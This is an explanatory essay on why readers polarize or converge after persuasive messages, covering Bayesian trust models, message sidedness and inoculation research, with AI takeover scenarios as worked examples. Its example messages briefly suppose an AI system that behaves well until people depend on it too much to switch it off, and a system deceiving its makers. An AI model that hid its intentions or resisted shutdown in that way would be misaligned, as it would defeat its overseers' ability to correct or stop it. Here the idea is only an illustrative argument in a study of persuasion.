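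## Can reasonable people move apart after reading the same things?

Two people can read the same takeover scenario and the same reply, reason correctly about both, and end up further apart because they trust the two authors to different degrees. Moving away from a single message is harder to justify, since distrusting an author is usually a reason to ignore him rather than to believe the opposite. Experiments suggest that people reason roughly this way but move apart less than the theory predicts.

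### A model of trust

Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability r that an author is reliable. A reliable author asserts a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An unreliable author asserts it half the time either way, so his word is worth no more than a coin toss. The reader doesn't know which kind of author she is reading, so she averages over the two:

probability of the assertion if the claim is true = 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.4r

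probability of the assertion if the claim is false = 0.1r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 − 0.4r

Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio by which she should multiply her odds:

likelihood ratio = (0.5 + 0.4r) / (0.5 − 0.4r)

The ratio is 4 if r is 0.75 and 1.5 if r is 0.25. If the author denies the claim instead, the ratios are 1/4 and 1/1.5.

Suppose two readers, Maya and Tom, both give AI takeover a probability of 30%. Maya trusts a takeover scenario's author at 0.75 and a counter-scenario's author at 0.25. Tom trusts them the other way round. For simplicity, suppose the first author claims that takeover will happen and the second claims that it won't.

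| What they read | Maya's credence | Tom's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| Takeover scenario only | 63% | 39% |
| Counter-scenario only | 22% | 10% |
| Both | 53% | 14% |

Either text alone moves both readers in the same direction. Reading both raises Maya's belief and lowers Tom's, because each gives more weight to a different author. The order of reading makes no difference.

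Differences in trust can also polarize people who, unlike Maya and Tom, disagree at the start. Suppose a sceptic at 5% trusts the authors as Tom does, and a worried reader at 40% trusts them as Maya does. After reading both texts, they end at 2% and 64%, so the gap grows from 35 percentage points to 62. If each instead trusted the author from the other camp, they would end at 12% and 20%, only 8 points apart. The model predicts polarization only if people tend to trust the authors they already agree with.

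This may explain why Guess and Coppock found so little polarization when they showed people evidence on both sides. They attributed the gun control and death penalty studies to invented researchers, so neither camp had more reason than the other to trust them. Readers of *AI 2027* and Buterin's reply may already have opinions about the authors.

### When a message moves readers the other way

Distrust alone, like a low opinion of a study, can shrink an update but not reverse it. As r falls towards 0, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 but never below it.

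To move against the author, a reader has to think he may be misleading, meaning that he is more likely to assert the claim when it is false. Suppose a misleading author asserts it 10% of the time if it is true and 90% if it is false, and let m be the probability that the author is of this kind. The likelihood ratio becomes:

(0.5 + 0.4(r − m)) / (0.5 − 0.4(r − m))

This ratio is below 1 only if m is greater than r. With r at 0.1 and m at 0.4, the ratio is about 0.61, and a credence of 30% falls to 21%. Someone might think this way about warnings from an AI company if he believes that companies talk up the dangers mainly when their products disappoint. That is a stronger accusation than bias, because a warning from an author who predicts disaster regardless of the evidence would leave the reader's credence unchanged.

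A reader can also move away from an honest author's conclusion because his argument is weak. Suppose she thinks an able author would find a strong argument for takeover 60% of the time if takeover is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. He would then have only a weak argument 40% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. A weak argument therefore halves the odds she gives to takeover, and her credence falls from 30% to 18%.

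This only makes sense if she respects the author, because a weak argument from someone incompetent is little evidence of whether a better one exists. She must also be willing to move the other way. On the same assumptions, a strong argument should have raised her credence to 56%.

### Losing trust in the author

Readers also learn something about an author from the message. A sceptic who gives takeover a probability of 5% expects a reliable author to predict it 14% of the time (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) and an unreliable one to predict it 50% of the time. So if he thought the author was 75% likely to be reliable before reading a takeover scenario, he should lower that to 46% afterwards. He should still raise his probability of takeover from 5% to 17%.

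Because he has lost some trust in the author, the author's word on an unrelated question will now have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 for him instead of 4. A worried reader who began with the same trust but a credence of 40% would lower her trust only to 0.72, leaving a ratio of about 3.7. Because the two readers disagreed about one of the author's claims, his later claims will move them by different amounts. Formal models by O'Connor and Weatherall (2018) and by Henderson and Gebharter (2021) also explain polarization by how people distribute their trust.

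The sceptic should not use his lowered trust in the author to weigh the same message that lowered it. If he did, his credence would rise to only 10% instead of 17%, because he would be counting the implausibility of takeover twice, once in his starting odds and again in his lowered trust.

### Background beliefs that change what evidence means

Beliefs about an author's reliability are among many background beliefs that affect how people read evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows more generally when such beliefs can move reasonable people's views in opposite directions. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that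 Jones is stronger.

Jern and colleagues consider people who agree on how the parts of a situation are related, such as how often a medical test gives the wrong result, and differ only in their starting credences. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, two such people must move in the same direction. One cannot rise while the other falls, whether that would bring them closer together or further apart. They can move in opposite directions when something else also affects the evidence, as the choice of colours does in the chess game.

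They apply this to the 1979 death penalty experiment. Suppose that studies find the truth 90% of the time when the prevailing expert view is correct, but only half the time when it is wrong, because of researchers' bias. Suppose also that each participant thinks the experts probably disagree with them. A supporter is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, but gives only a 20% chance that experts think so too. An opponent is equally confident that it doesn't, and equally doubtful that experts agree.

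Two conflicting studies are then a sign that the experts are wrong, because a given pair of opposite results is 25% likely if the experts are wrong and only 9% likely if they are right. Both participants believe the experts disagree with them, so both take the conflict as support for their own side. The supporter's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, and the opponent's falls from 20% to about 12%.

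But this result depends on a disagreement that the two could settle by looking up what experts think. If both learned that most experts believed in deterrence, the same two studies would lower both their credences, to 59% and 8%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 participants could have reasoned like this, because the data do not rule it out. Those participants may also have polarized little, since later researchers who asked for opinions before and after the reading mostly found no polarization.

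They also offer an explanation of Batson's 1975 study, in which Christian believers became firmer in their faith after reading a report that undermined it. In their model, people with a Christian worldview expect others to challenge their faith, and expect this slightly more if the faith is true, so a challenge counts as evidence for it. With the numbers they chose, a believer's credence in the faith rises from 82% to 87% while a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%. The model shows that a single message can push people who reason correctly further apart, but it fits Batson's study badly, because the believers whose faith grew had accepted the report as factual. Expecting attacks on one's faith is a good reason to dismiss a false report, but it is hard to see why it should make a true report strengthen that faith.

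Jern and colleagues tested whether such results require carefully chosen numbers by setting the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each kind of model. Simulated pairs of people moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials. The effect is therefore not limited to a few special examples, though we can learn little from random probabilities about how often it occurs in real disputes.

### Distrust of climate scientists

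In 2016, the psychologists John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky tried to estimate background beliefs from data instead of assuming them. They surveyed 400 Australians and 325 Americans, and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming most among people who supported free markets. In the United States, strong supporters of free markets who read the message accepted human-caused warming less than similar people who had not read it.

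Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted a model linking support for free markets, trust in climate scientists, belief in human-caused warming, and the existence of a consensus. In the American data, someone who distrusts the scientists would put the probability of a consensus at 0.84 if humans were not causing warming and 0.04 if they were. For that person, news of a consensus would be strong evidence against human-caused warming. The Australian estimates were 0.48 and 0.94, so the same news should make even a distrustful Australian somewhat more convinced that humans are causing warming. In terms of the trust model, distrustful Australians still treated the scientists as partly reliable (an r of about 0.4), while distrustful Americans treated them as misleading. Cook and Lewandowsky suggest that these Americans may suspect scientists of colluding to manufacture agreement.

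The estimate of 0.04 is shaky because few people distrust climate scientists but still believe that humans are causing warming. The contrast between the countries was barely detectable on one measure of belief and fell just short of detectable on another. A 2015 study by van der Linden and others found that a similar message persuaded American conservatives more than liberals. Fitting a model of this kind shows only that some set of beliefs would make the reaction reasonable. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it is reasonable to expect scientists to fake a consensus.

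### Do people reason this way?

In most studies of polarization, nobody knows what participants assumed about the experts or the researchers. Jern and colleagues therefore invented a medical problem and supplied the background information. In it, a patient has one of four diseases, two of them "allozedic" and two "hypozedic", and the question is which class the disease belongs to.

Suppose a doctor gives the two allozedic diseases probabilities of 5% and 30%, and the two hypozedic ones 25% and 40%. One test points to the 5% disease and another to the 40% disease. The tests can't both be right, and she has good reason to doubt the one that points to the rare disease. Her credence that the disease is hypozedic should rise from 65% to about 82%. The same two results could make a doctor who thought the allozedic diseases were more common surer of the opposite diagnosis. If the tests had instead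 pointed to the 30% and 25% diseases, both doctors should have ended up with a credence of 50% that the disease is hypozedic.

Jern and colleagues showed 417 people a chart of how common the diseases were, followed by two conflicting test results. Among participants who also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain of their first diagnosis when the theory implied that they should, compared with 22% in a control group whose results gave no reason to change. When the theory implied that they should become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group.

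People's starting beliefs thus affected how they read the conflicting results, roughly as the theory predicts, but many participants did not follow the theory. Among those who did not have to choose between the tests, the most common response was to become less certain, even when they should have become more certain.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), repeated the experiment with 314 people and found the same pattern in the direction of change. Participants who should have become less certain clearly did, but those who should have become more certain ended, on average, hardly more certain than the control group. The results best fit a model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. Limited attention may therefore keep people closer together than perfect reasoning would.

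These experiments show that people can diverge without motivated reasoning, since nobody has a stake in whether an imaginary disease is allozedic. The results can't establish how much of the disagreement over real issues arises in the same way.

*The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2018) provides some evidence on real issues. Bardolph and Coulson asked 141 students to read three arguments for and three against either animal testing or the death penalty. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Bardolph and Coulson corrected for the usual drift towards milder answers by using each student's answers on the other issue, which the student had read nothing about.

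Students' attitudes moved towards the side whose arguments earlier participants had rated as stronger. Students also moved towards the side they had rated more favourably than others did. One would expect both results if people weigh arguments by their quality and in light of their own background beliefs. But the students' own ratings may have been a result of persuasion rather than its cause, since someone who has just been convinced by an argument will probably call it strong.

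### Are the starting beliefs themselves reasonable?

A theorist with enough freedom to choose background beliefs can make almost any reaction look reasonable. Tom trusts the takeover author at 0.25. Bayes' rule determines how he should update given that trust, but not whether the trust is justified. His fall to 14% is sensible if he set that figure because the author's earlier forecasts failed. If he merely dislikes the author's friends, his arithmetic is still correct, but his conclusion is no better justified than his dislike.

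According to Jern and colleagues, Lord and colleagues accepted that people may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts what they already believe. But they called it a "sin" for their participants to then use the evidence, judged in this biased way, to strengthen the belief that had justified the doubt. Jern and colleagues reply that the doctor does this when she dismisses the test for the rare disease, and that she is right to. She would be wrong only if she ruled out any chance that the test was accurate.

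Some reactions are unreasonable whatever a person's background beliefs. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Similarly, no beliefs could justify the reaction of a reader who would become more worried about AI after reading either a weak counter-scenario or a strong one. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning similar readers to read the weak version or the strong one.

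The philosopher Kevin Dorst has a more general objection to these models. According to standard Bayesian theory, a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose Maya is about to open an article by the takeover author. On her assumptions, there is a 38% chance that he will predict takeover, which would raise her credence to 63%, and a 62% chance that he will deny it, which would lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 30%, her current credence. She can expect the article to change her credence, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower it on average.

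Yet people can often predict which way their beliefs will move. Someone who decides to follow only writers alarmed about AI can probably guess that she will be more alarmed in a year. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that under standard Bayesian assumptions, any polarization that people can predict is irrational, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust.

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst grants that the standard models can explain why people keep disagreeing and why they sometimes diverge after seeing the same evidence. But he thinks the models fail to explain why beliefs shift so predictably when people sort themselves into like-minded groups. He argues that the standard assumptions are too strict, not that such people are irrational, because evidence is often ambiguous and a reasonable person can be unsure how to respond to it.

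The objection also shows that the example of Maya and Tom is simplified. Most people who open *AI 2027* already know that it describes an AI takeover. If the author's word were all that mattered, they should have updated their beliefs when they first heard of the scenario, and reading it should change nothing. But by reading it they learn how good the argument is, which the trust model leaves out.

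### Does it matter whose name is on the argument?

If trust matters as much as the model implies, the same argument should persuade people more when it comes from someone they trust. Two recent experiments varied the apparent source, and neither found a difference in persuasion.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked about 3,300 people in the United States and Britain to write down their position on a political issue that mattered to them. A large language model then wrote a counterargument, which participants read as a reply from another social media user. The researchers randomly varied whether this user claimed to belong to the participant's own party, claimed to belong to the opposing party, or mentioned no party. They also varied the reply's tone, its openness to compromise, and whether it offered evidence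 or only expressed feelings such as anger.

The user's party had no detectable effect on how strongly participants held their position afterwards, how certain they were of it, or how open they were to other views on the issue. But participants did notice the label, and they saw opponents as more extreme and attacked them more often along party lines.

This is weaker evidence against the trust model than it seems. Replacing evidence with an expression of anger made no difference to people's positions either, which suggests that the replies may hardly have moved participants, who had chosen issues they cared about. All of them read a counterargument, so there was no unexposed group to show whether the replies had any effect. If nobody moved, the experiment could not show whether a trusted source would have moved them further.

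*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem because its participants did change their minds. Each of 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject, and then discussed it with an AI system that argued against it. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between participants who knew they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to an "expert".

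Not everyone believed the label. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. A higher share of the expert group also dropped out (47.5% versus 42.7%), but the result held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded participants. That is plausible, but participants may have trusted an AI and an expert about equally, in which case the trust model also predicts no difference. A stronger test would compare an expert with someone the participants distrusted. The evidence comparing AI with experts is also mixed, since Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when readers thought a human expert had written them.

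In both experiments, people could judge much of the argument for themselves. Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked can consider a specific explanation of a specific photograph, whoever offers it. Readers of a takeover scenario have less evidence for judging a claim that an AI system will deceive its makers in 2027, and may have to rely more on their opinion of the author. Researchers could test this by giving people the same scenario attributed to different sources, such as a respected forecaster, an AI company and a well-known critic of the industry. They would also need a group that read nothing, to distinguish between readers ignoring an author and readers moving further from the author's view.

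## Does it help a message to state and answer the opposing case?

On average, a message that states the opposing case and answers it is slightly more persuasive than one that ignores it, while a message that states the opposing case without answering it is slightly less persuasive. Results vary a lot between experiments. Most of these experiments measure how far people move towards the author's view, not whether people who disagree end up closer together.

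### Three kinds of message

Suppose a writer wants to convince readers that AI systems will take control from humans by 2035. She could write any of these:

- One-sided message: "AI systems will take control by 2035, because companies are racing to build systems they can't reliably control."
- Two-sided message without refutation: the same sentence, followed by "It is true that a company can switch off a system that misbehaves."
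- Refutational two-sided message: both sentences, followed by "But a system that expects this can behave well until people depend on it too much to switch it off."

Early researchers compared only one-sided and two-sided messages, without asking whether the two-sided ones answered the objections they raised.

### How long would the war with Japan last?

In early 1945, the US Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic about the war ending soon. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, working for the War Department, used this problem to test whether a message should mention the other side. Schramm (1960) reprinted their 1949 account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

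They produced two radio programmes in which a commentator argued that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided programme lasted 15 minutes and covered Japan's large army, its stockpiles, and the difficulty of supplying troops across the Pacific. The two-sided programme contained the same material plus four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. In effect, it argued that the war would be long despite these advantages, so it falls between the two kinds of two-sided message.

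In the first week of April, soldiers in eight training companies filled in what they thought was a general opinion survey. A week later, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme, another heard the two-sided one, and a third heard neither. All of them then estimated again how long the war would last. Hovland and colleagues could match 625 men's anonymous answers from the two surveys by details such as date of birth.

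The table shows the percentage of men whose estimate rose by at least half a year, minus the percentage whose estimate fell by at least that much. The same difference for men who heard no programme has been subtracted from each figure.

| First estimate and schooling | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two years, all men | 36 | 48 |
| Less than two years, did not finish high school | 44 | 51 |
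| Less than two years, finished high school | 30 | 44 |
| Two years or more, all men | 52 | 23 |
| Two years or more, did not finish high school | 64 | −3 |
| Two years or more, finished high school | 39 | 54 |

Hovland and colleagues concluded that the two-sided programme worked better on men who disagreed with the commentator and on better-educated men, and the one-sided programme on men who already agreed and on less-educated men. But of the four groups by education and initial opinion, the one-sided programme did better in only one, the less-educated men who already expected a long war. The two-sided programme did better among better-educated men who expected a long war.

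The exception was striking but rests on few men. Only about a quarter of the soldiers expected a long war at the start, so the figure of −3 probably comes from roughly 30 of them. Hovland and colleagues calculated that a difference this large between the programmes would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation seems to treat the men as independent, although whole platoons heard the programmes together.

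The experiment also shows that the more persuasive message does not necessarily leave people with more accurate beliefs. Japan announced its surrender just over three months after V-E Day, so the men who had expected a short war were right.

### The argument both programmes left out

Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could not take a public position on it. Less than a week before the soldiers heard the programmes, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked what important facts were missing, 23% of those who heard the two-sided programme mentioned Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided programme.

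The omission seems to have hurt the two-sided programme's reputation among optimists who were counting on a lot of Soviet help. Only 37% of them thought it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided programme. Among other optimists, the two-sided programme did slightly better, with 61% compared with 56% for the one-sided programme.

Hovland and colleagues warned that a message that tries to cover both sides may "boomerang" if it omits an important argument the audience knows. Their data on persuasion support this only weakly. The two-sided programme changed more minds than the one-sided one even among the men counting on Soviet help (43% against 36%). Its advantage was larger among the other optimists (52% against 36%), but each group had fewer than 90 men, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

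### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

A single experiment can mislead because one version of a message may be better written. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, therefore used 17 messages to test the results of an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Messages that stated and answered the opposing case were the most persuasive, followed by messages that left it out and then messages that stated it without answering it. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found the same order. Its results did not support the wartime experiment's suggestion that the best choice depends on whether the audience already agrees.

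In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published another meta-analysis. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes its results as correlations:

| Compared with one-sided messages | Studies | Average difference in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational two-sided messages | 42 | +0.08 |
| Two-sided messages without refutation | 65 | −0.05 |

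A correlation of 0.08 is small. If half of all readers ended up agreeing with the author, it would mean that about 54% agreed after a refutational message and 46% after a one-sided one. But it also equals about 0.16 standard deviations, which is more than the entire effect of a typical message in Coppock's survey experiments. Adding a rebuttal probably doesn't matter more than the rest of the message, so the figure may be too high, perhaps because researchers were more likely to publish their more successful experiments.

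The 107 comparisons average almost exactly zero when messages that answer the objections they raise are pooled with messages that don't. The results vary so much that a new experiment of the same general kind could plausibly find a correlation anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. Whether a message answers its objections can explain only part of this spread, because the averages for the two kinds of message are just 0.13 apart.

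Some of the variation depends on whether the message is an advertisement. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that answered objections were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Messages that raised objections without answering them were no more credible than one-sided ones, and they were less persuasive. In advertising, answering objections made no clear difference to credibility or persuasiveness, though there were few studies. Advertising researchers have often found that two-sided advertisements are more credible than one-sided ones, but few distinguished between admitting a drawback and answering it. Shoppers may expect an advertiser to hide a product's faults, so a hotel that admits its rooms are small can surprise them with its honesty. Readers probably expect a political writer to have some reply to the other side, so an unanswered objection may look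 like a concession.

### Why an answer might help

One explanation is that a writer who raises a serious objection seems more credible, because readers may conclude that she has considered the evidence and isn't hiding the part that hurts her case. According to *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, two-sided corrections of misinformation have worked especially well on people who strongly believed the false claim, partly because those people appreciated that the source had acknowledged their view. But credibility can't easily explain the wartime results. The soldiers as a whole rated the two-sided programme as slightly less complete than the one-sided one, yet it changed more minds among those who disagreed with it.

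Answering the opposing case may also leave readers with fewer counterarguments. Hovland and colleagues expected that men who disagreed with the commentator would rehearse their own arguments while he spoke, and would resent him for ignoring them. This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people work harder to refute arguments they dislike. If the writer answers an objection just as readers think of it, they have less reason to dismiss the rest. But the wartime study did not record what the men were thinking, so it can't confirm this explanation.

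Raising an objection can also weaken a message, because some readers will not have thought of it. Suppose two readers both give AI takeover a probability of 20%. Only one has considered that a company could switch a dangerous system off, and her 20% already takes this objection into account. Both would give the writer's main argument a likelihood ratio of 3 and the objection, if unanswered, a ratio of 1/2. The writer's answer is only partly convincing and raises the objection's ratio to 3/4.

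| Message | Objection is new to the reader | Reader has already counted it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 43% | 43% |
| Two-sided without refutation | 27% | 43% |
| Refutational two-sided | 36% | 53% |

Repeating an objection has no effect on readers who already knew it, and answering it removes some of the doubt it had caused. Readers who hadn't heard the objection find even a refutational message less persuasive than a one-sided one, because the answer doesn't fully remove the doubt the message has just created. Hovland and colleagues thought this might be why the two-sided programme failed with less-educated men who already agreed with it. These men may not have thought of the American advantages before the commentator listed them.

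The example leaves out credibility, which could make up for the loss. It also assumes that the messages differ only in the objection and the answer. In real experiments, a refutational message may be more persuasive partly because it contains an extra argument. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports a correlation of 0.14 in favour of messages that spell out their supporting arguments more fully, without reference to the other side. To isolate the effect of refutation, researchers would have to compare it with an equally strong additional argument for the writer's own case.

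### A more persuasive message may not bring camps together

A message that states and refutes the opposing case narrows the gap between supporters and opponents only if it persuades opponents more than supporters.

The wartime experiment provides some evidence on whether the message brought the two camps closer, because it tracked both and included a comparison group. The two-sided programme raised the estimates of 48% of the men who had expected a short war and 23% of those who had expected a long one, which suggests that the camps may have moved closer. The one-sided programme raised the estimates of 36% and 52% respectively, which suggests that they may have moved apart. But Hovland and colleagues counted how many men changed their estimate, not by how much, so the figures can't show whether the gap narrowed or widened. Among men who had finished high school, the two-sided programme also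 moved a larger share of those who already agreed with it than of those who disagreed.

### Counter-scenarios that answer *AI 2027*

Counter-scenarios also differ in how they treat the opposing case. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* is refutational, since he sets aside its dates and disputes one step in its argument, that people could not defend themselves. In the "Optimistic" timeline, a chip shortage holds AI back, but what would happen after the shortage is left open, which resembles raising an objection about takeover without answering it. The "Plateau" scenario works as a one-sided message about slow progress.

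Accepting a rival's premises can affect sceptics and worried readers differently. Suppose both think that a takeover by 2035 requires AI systems to become capable of it and then to succeed. The worried reader gives the first step a probability of 80% and the second, if the first happens, 50%, for an overall probability of 40%. The sceptic gives 10% and 50%, for an overall probability of 5%.

Both now read Buterin's reply and lower the second figure from 50% to 30%. The worried reader's credence in takeover falls from 40% to 24%. The sceptic's would fall from 5% to 3%, but he may notice that a critic of *AI 2027* was willing to discuss superhuman AI within a few years. If this makes him raise the first figure from 10% to 20%, his credence in takeover rises to 6%. The gap between the two readers then shrinks from 35 percentage points to 18, partly because the reply made the sceptic more worried.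 He should be careful about raising the first figure, since Buterin accepts the dates for the sake of argument and expects slower progress himself.

A scenario like "Plateau" disputes the first step instead, so it doesn't give the sceptic that reason to worry more. It may be less persuasive to a worried reader who expects AI systems to speed up AI research, as they do in *AI 2027*, unless it addresses that argument. If she reacts as the soldiers did when the Soviet Union was left out, she will mind the omission less in a story that wasn't presented as an answer to *AI 2027* than in a point-by-point reply such as Harms's.

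## Does a warning and rebuttal in advance make readers resist a rival scenario?

A warning and rebuttal in advance probably does make readers somewhat more resistant. People who have read a rebuttal of an argument usually change their minds less when they later meet the argument, although this resistance weakens within weeks. Psychologists call the technique inoculation, or prebunking. They designed it to protect beliefs they took to be true, but it could make readers resist sound arguments as well as misleading ones. Nobody seems to have tested it on forecasts about AI.

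### How inoculation is supposed to work

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the idea around 1960 by analogy with vaccination. A person hears that her belief may be attacked, reads a weakened version of the attack and its refutation, and later meets the attack at full strength. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which people learned that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, and read facts that refuted the misleading claims. This partly protected them against the claims when they read them later.

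The refutation resembles a refutational two-sided message, but researchers who study inoculation measure how people respond to what they read next.

McGuire began with cultural truisms, which Fransen (2023) defines as beliefs widely shared in a society and hardly ever questioned. He thought people held such beliefs confidently but could not defend them, because they had never needed to. A weak objection should show them that the belief is vulnerable and prompt them to look for arguments in its favour.

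### An experiment on health advice

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) includes an experiment that tested 168 students on four pieces of health advice, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The students thought they were taking a test of analytical ability. They had five minutes to read each text of about 600 words and underline its main points.

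A refutation defending yearly check-ups might mention the objection that they would swamp medical facilities, and then answer it in detail. The attack developed two objections at length, either those the student had seen refuted or two new ones. Some students read arguments for the advice instead of a refutation, and some read both.

Students' belief in the advice averaged 12.44 on a scale from 1 to 15 when they had read nothing about it and 9.94 when they had read only the attack. The table shows the averages when they had also read a defence.

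| Defence | Read before the attack; same objections | Read before the attack; new objections | Read after the attack; same objections | Read after the attack; new objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 | 12.31 | 9.62 |
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 | – | 10.42 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 | 12.19 | 11.66 |

Reading a refutation first prevented almost 90% of the damage to students' beliefs when the attack repeated the refuted objections, but practically none when it raised new ones. When students also read supporting arguments, new objections did only about half as much damage as they otherwise would have.

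In the experiment, a rebuttal worked about as well after the attack as before it. This gives little reason to prefer rebutting in advance, but the experiment lasted one two-hour session, and McGuire thought the order might matter over longer periods.

Students who read a refutation but no attack averaged 11.30, slightly below those who read nothing. The difference could be due to chance, or the refutations may have raised doubts without fully removing them.

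McGuire's method protects a belief whether or not it is correct. Another of his four truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer advise.

### How far the protection extends, and how long it lasts

In 2010, the communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains published a meta-analysis of inoculation experiments. On average, people who had been inoculated resisted the later attack about 0.43 standard deviations more than people who had received nothing. They also resisted it more than people who had read only supporting arguments.

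Unlike McGuire in 1961, Banas and Rains found that inoculation protected people equally well against refuted objections and new ones. To explain his result, McGuire suggested that people need time to think of arguments for a belief they have never had to defend. He and a colleague had found protection against new objections in two earlier studies, which left two days or a week between refutation and attack. But Banas and Rains found equal resistance whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, so McGuire's explanation doesn't fit the wider evidence well. They also found that resistance declined after two weeks.

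They also found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened by the coming attack, although threat is central to McGuire's theory. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* similarly found that players became better at recognizing misinformation because they had learned more about how persuasion works, and that feeling threatened did not explain the improvement. A warning may therefore matter less than the information that comes with it.

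Estimates of how long the effect lasts vary. The COVID-19 game was played over five days, and its effect had disappeared by the follow-up. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes experiments in which text-based inoculation had a weaker but still detectable effect after about 30 days.

### Games that teach the tricks

McGuire's students read refutations of particular arguments. Many recent researchers instead use short videos or games to teach people to recognize manipulation techniques, hoping to protect them against false claims on any subject.

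The best-known game is *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played. Players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists six techniques that players learn: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, stirring up conflict between groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling.

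In the largest test, about 14,000 people who chose to play an online game rated the reliability of the same headlines before and after playing. They trusted the false headlines less afterwards, but the test had no control group. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, then ran a randomized experiment with 198 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on ratings of false headlines, which is large for research on persuasion.

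### Better judgement or more distrust?

People who trust false headlines less after playing a game may have become better at spotting them, or they may have become more suspicious of all headlines. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by measuring both discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, and response bias, a general tendency to call items true or to call them false.

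In the simplest version of the theory, researchers calculate both from the share of true items that people call true and the share of false items that they call true:

discrimination = z(true items called true) − z(false items called true)

distrust = −½ × [z(true items called true) + z(false items called true)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 31% becomes −0.5. Suppose people believe 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones before playing a game. The table compares two possible results.

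| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discrimination | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After, if players judge better | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| After, if players distrust everything more | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Researchers who asked only about false headlines would see the same success in both cases. Subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't solve the problem, because in the distrust case the difference between true and false headlines grows from 34 points to 38 even though players are no better at telling them apart.

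Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players did not get better at telling them apart but rated more of them as false. In the experiment by Basol and colleagues, for example, players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, while their tendency to rate headlines as false rose by 0.47.

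In the large online test, discrimination between true and false headlines did improve (0.17), but distrust rose more (0.40). The true headlines had been widely reported, so players were sure of them and had no reason to doubt them after the game. The researchers had invented the false headlines, so players could become more suspicious of those. The apparent improvement in judgement could therefore reflect a general increase in distrust.

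General distrust can do harm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that refusing to believe that COVID-19 vaccines work is more dangerous than believing that 5G towers cause the disease. Most people also see more true news than false news, so general distrust could lead them to reject more true claims than false ones.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In response, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos both helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more distrustful overall.

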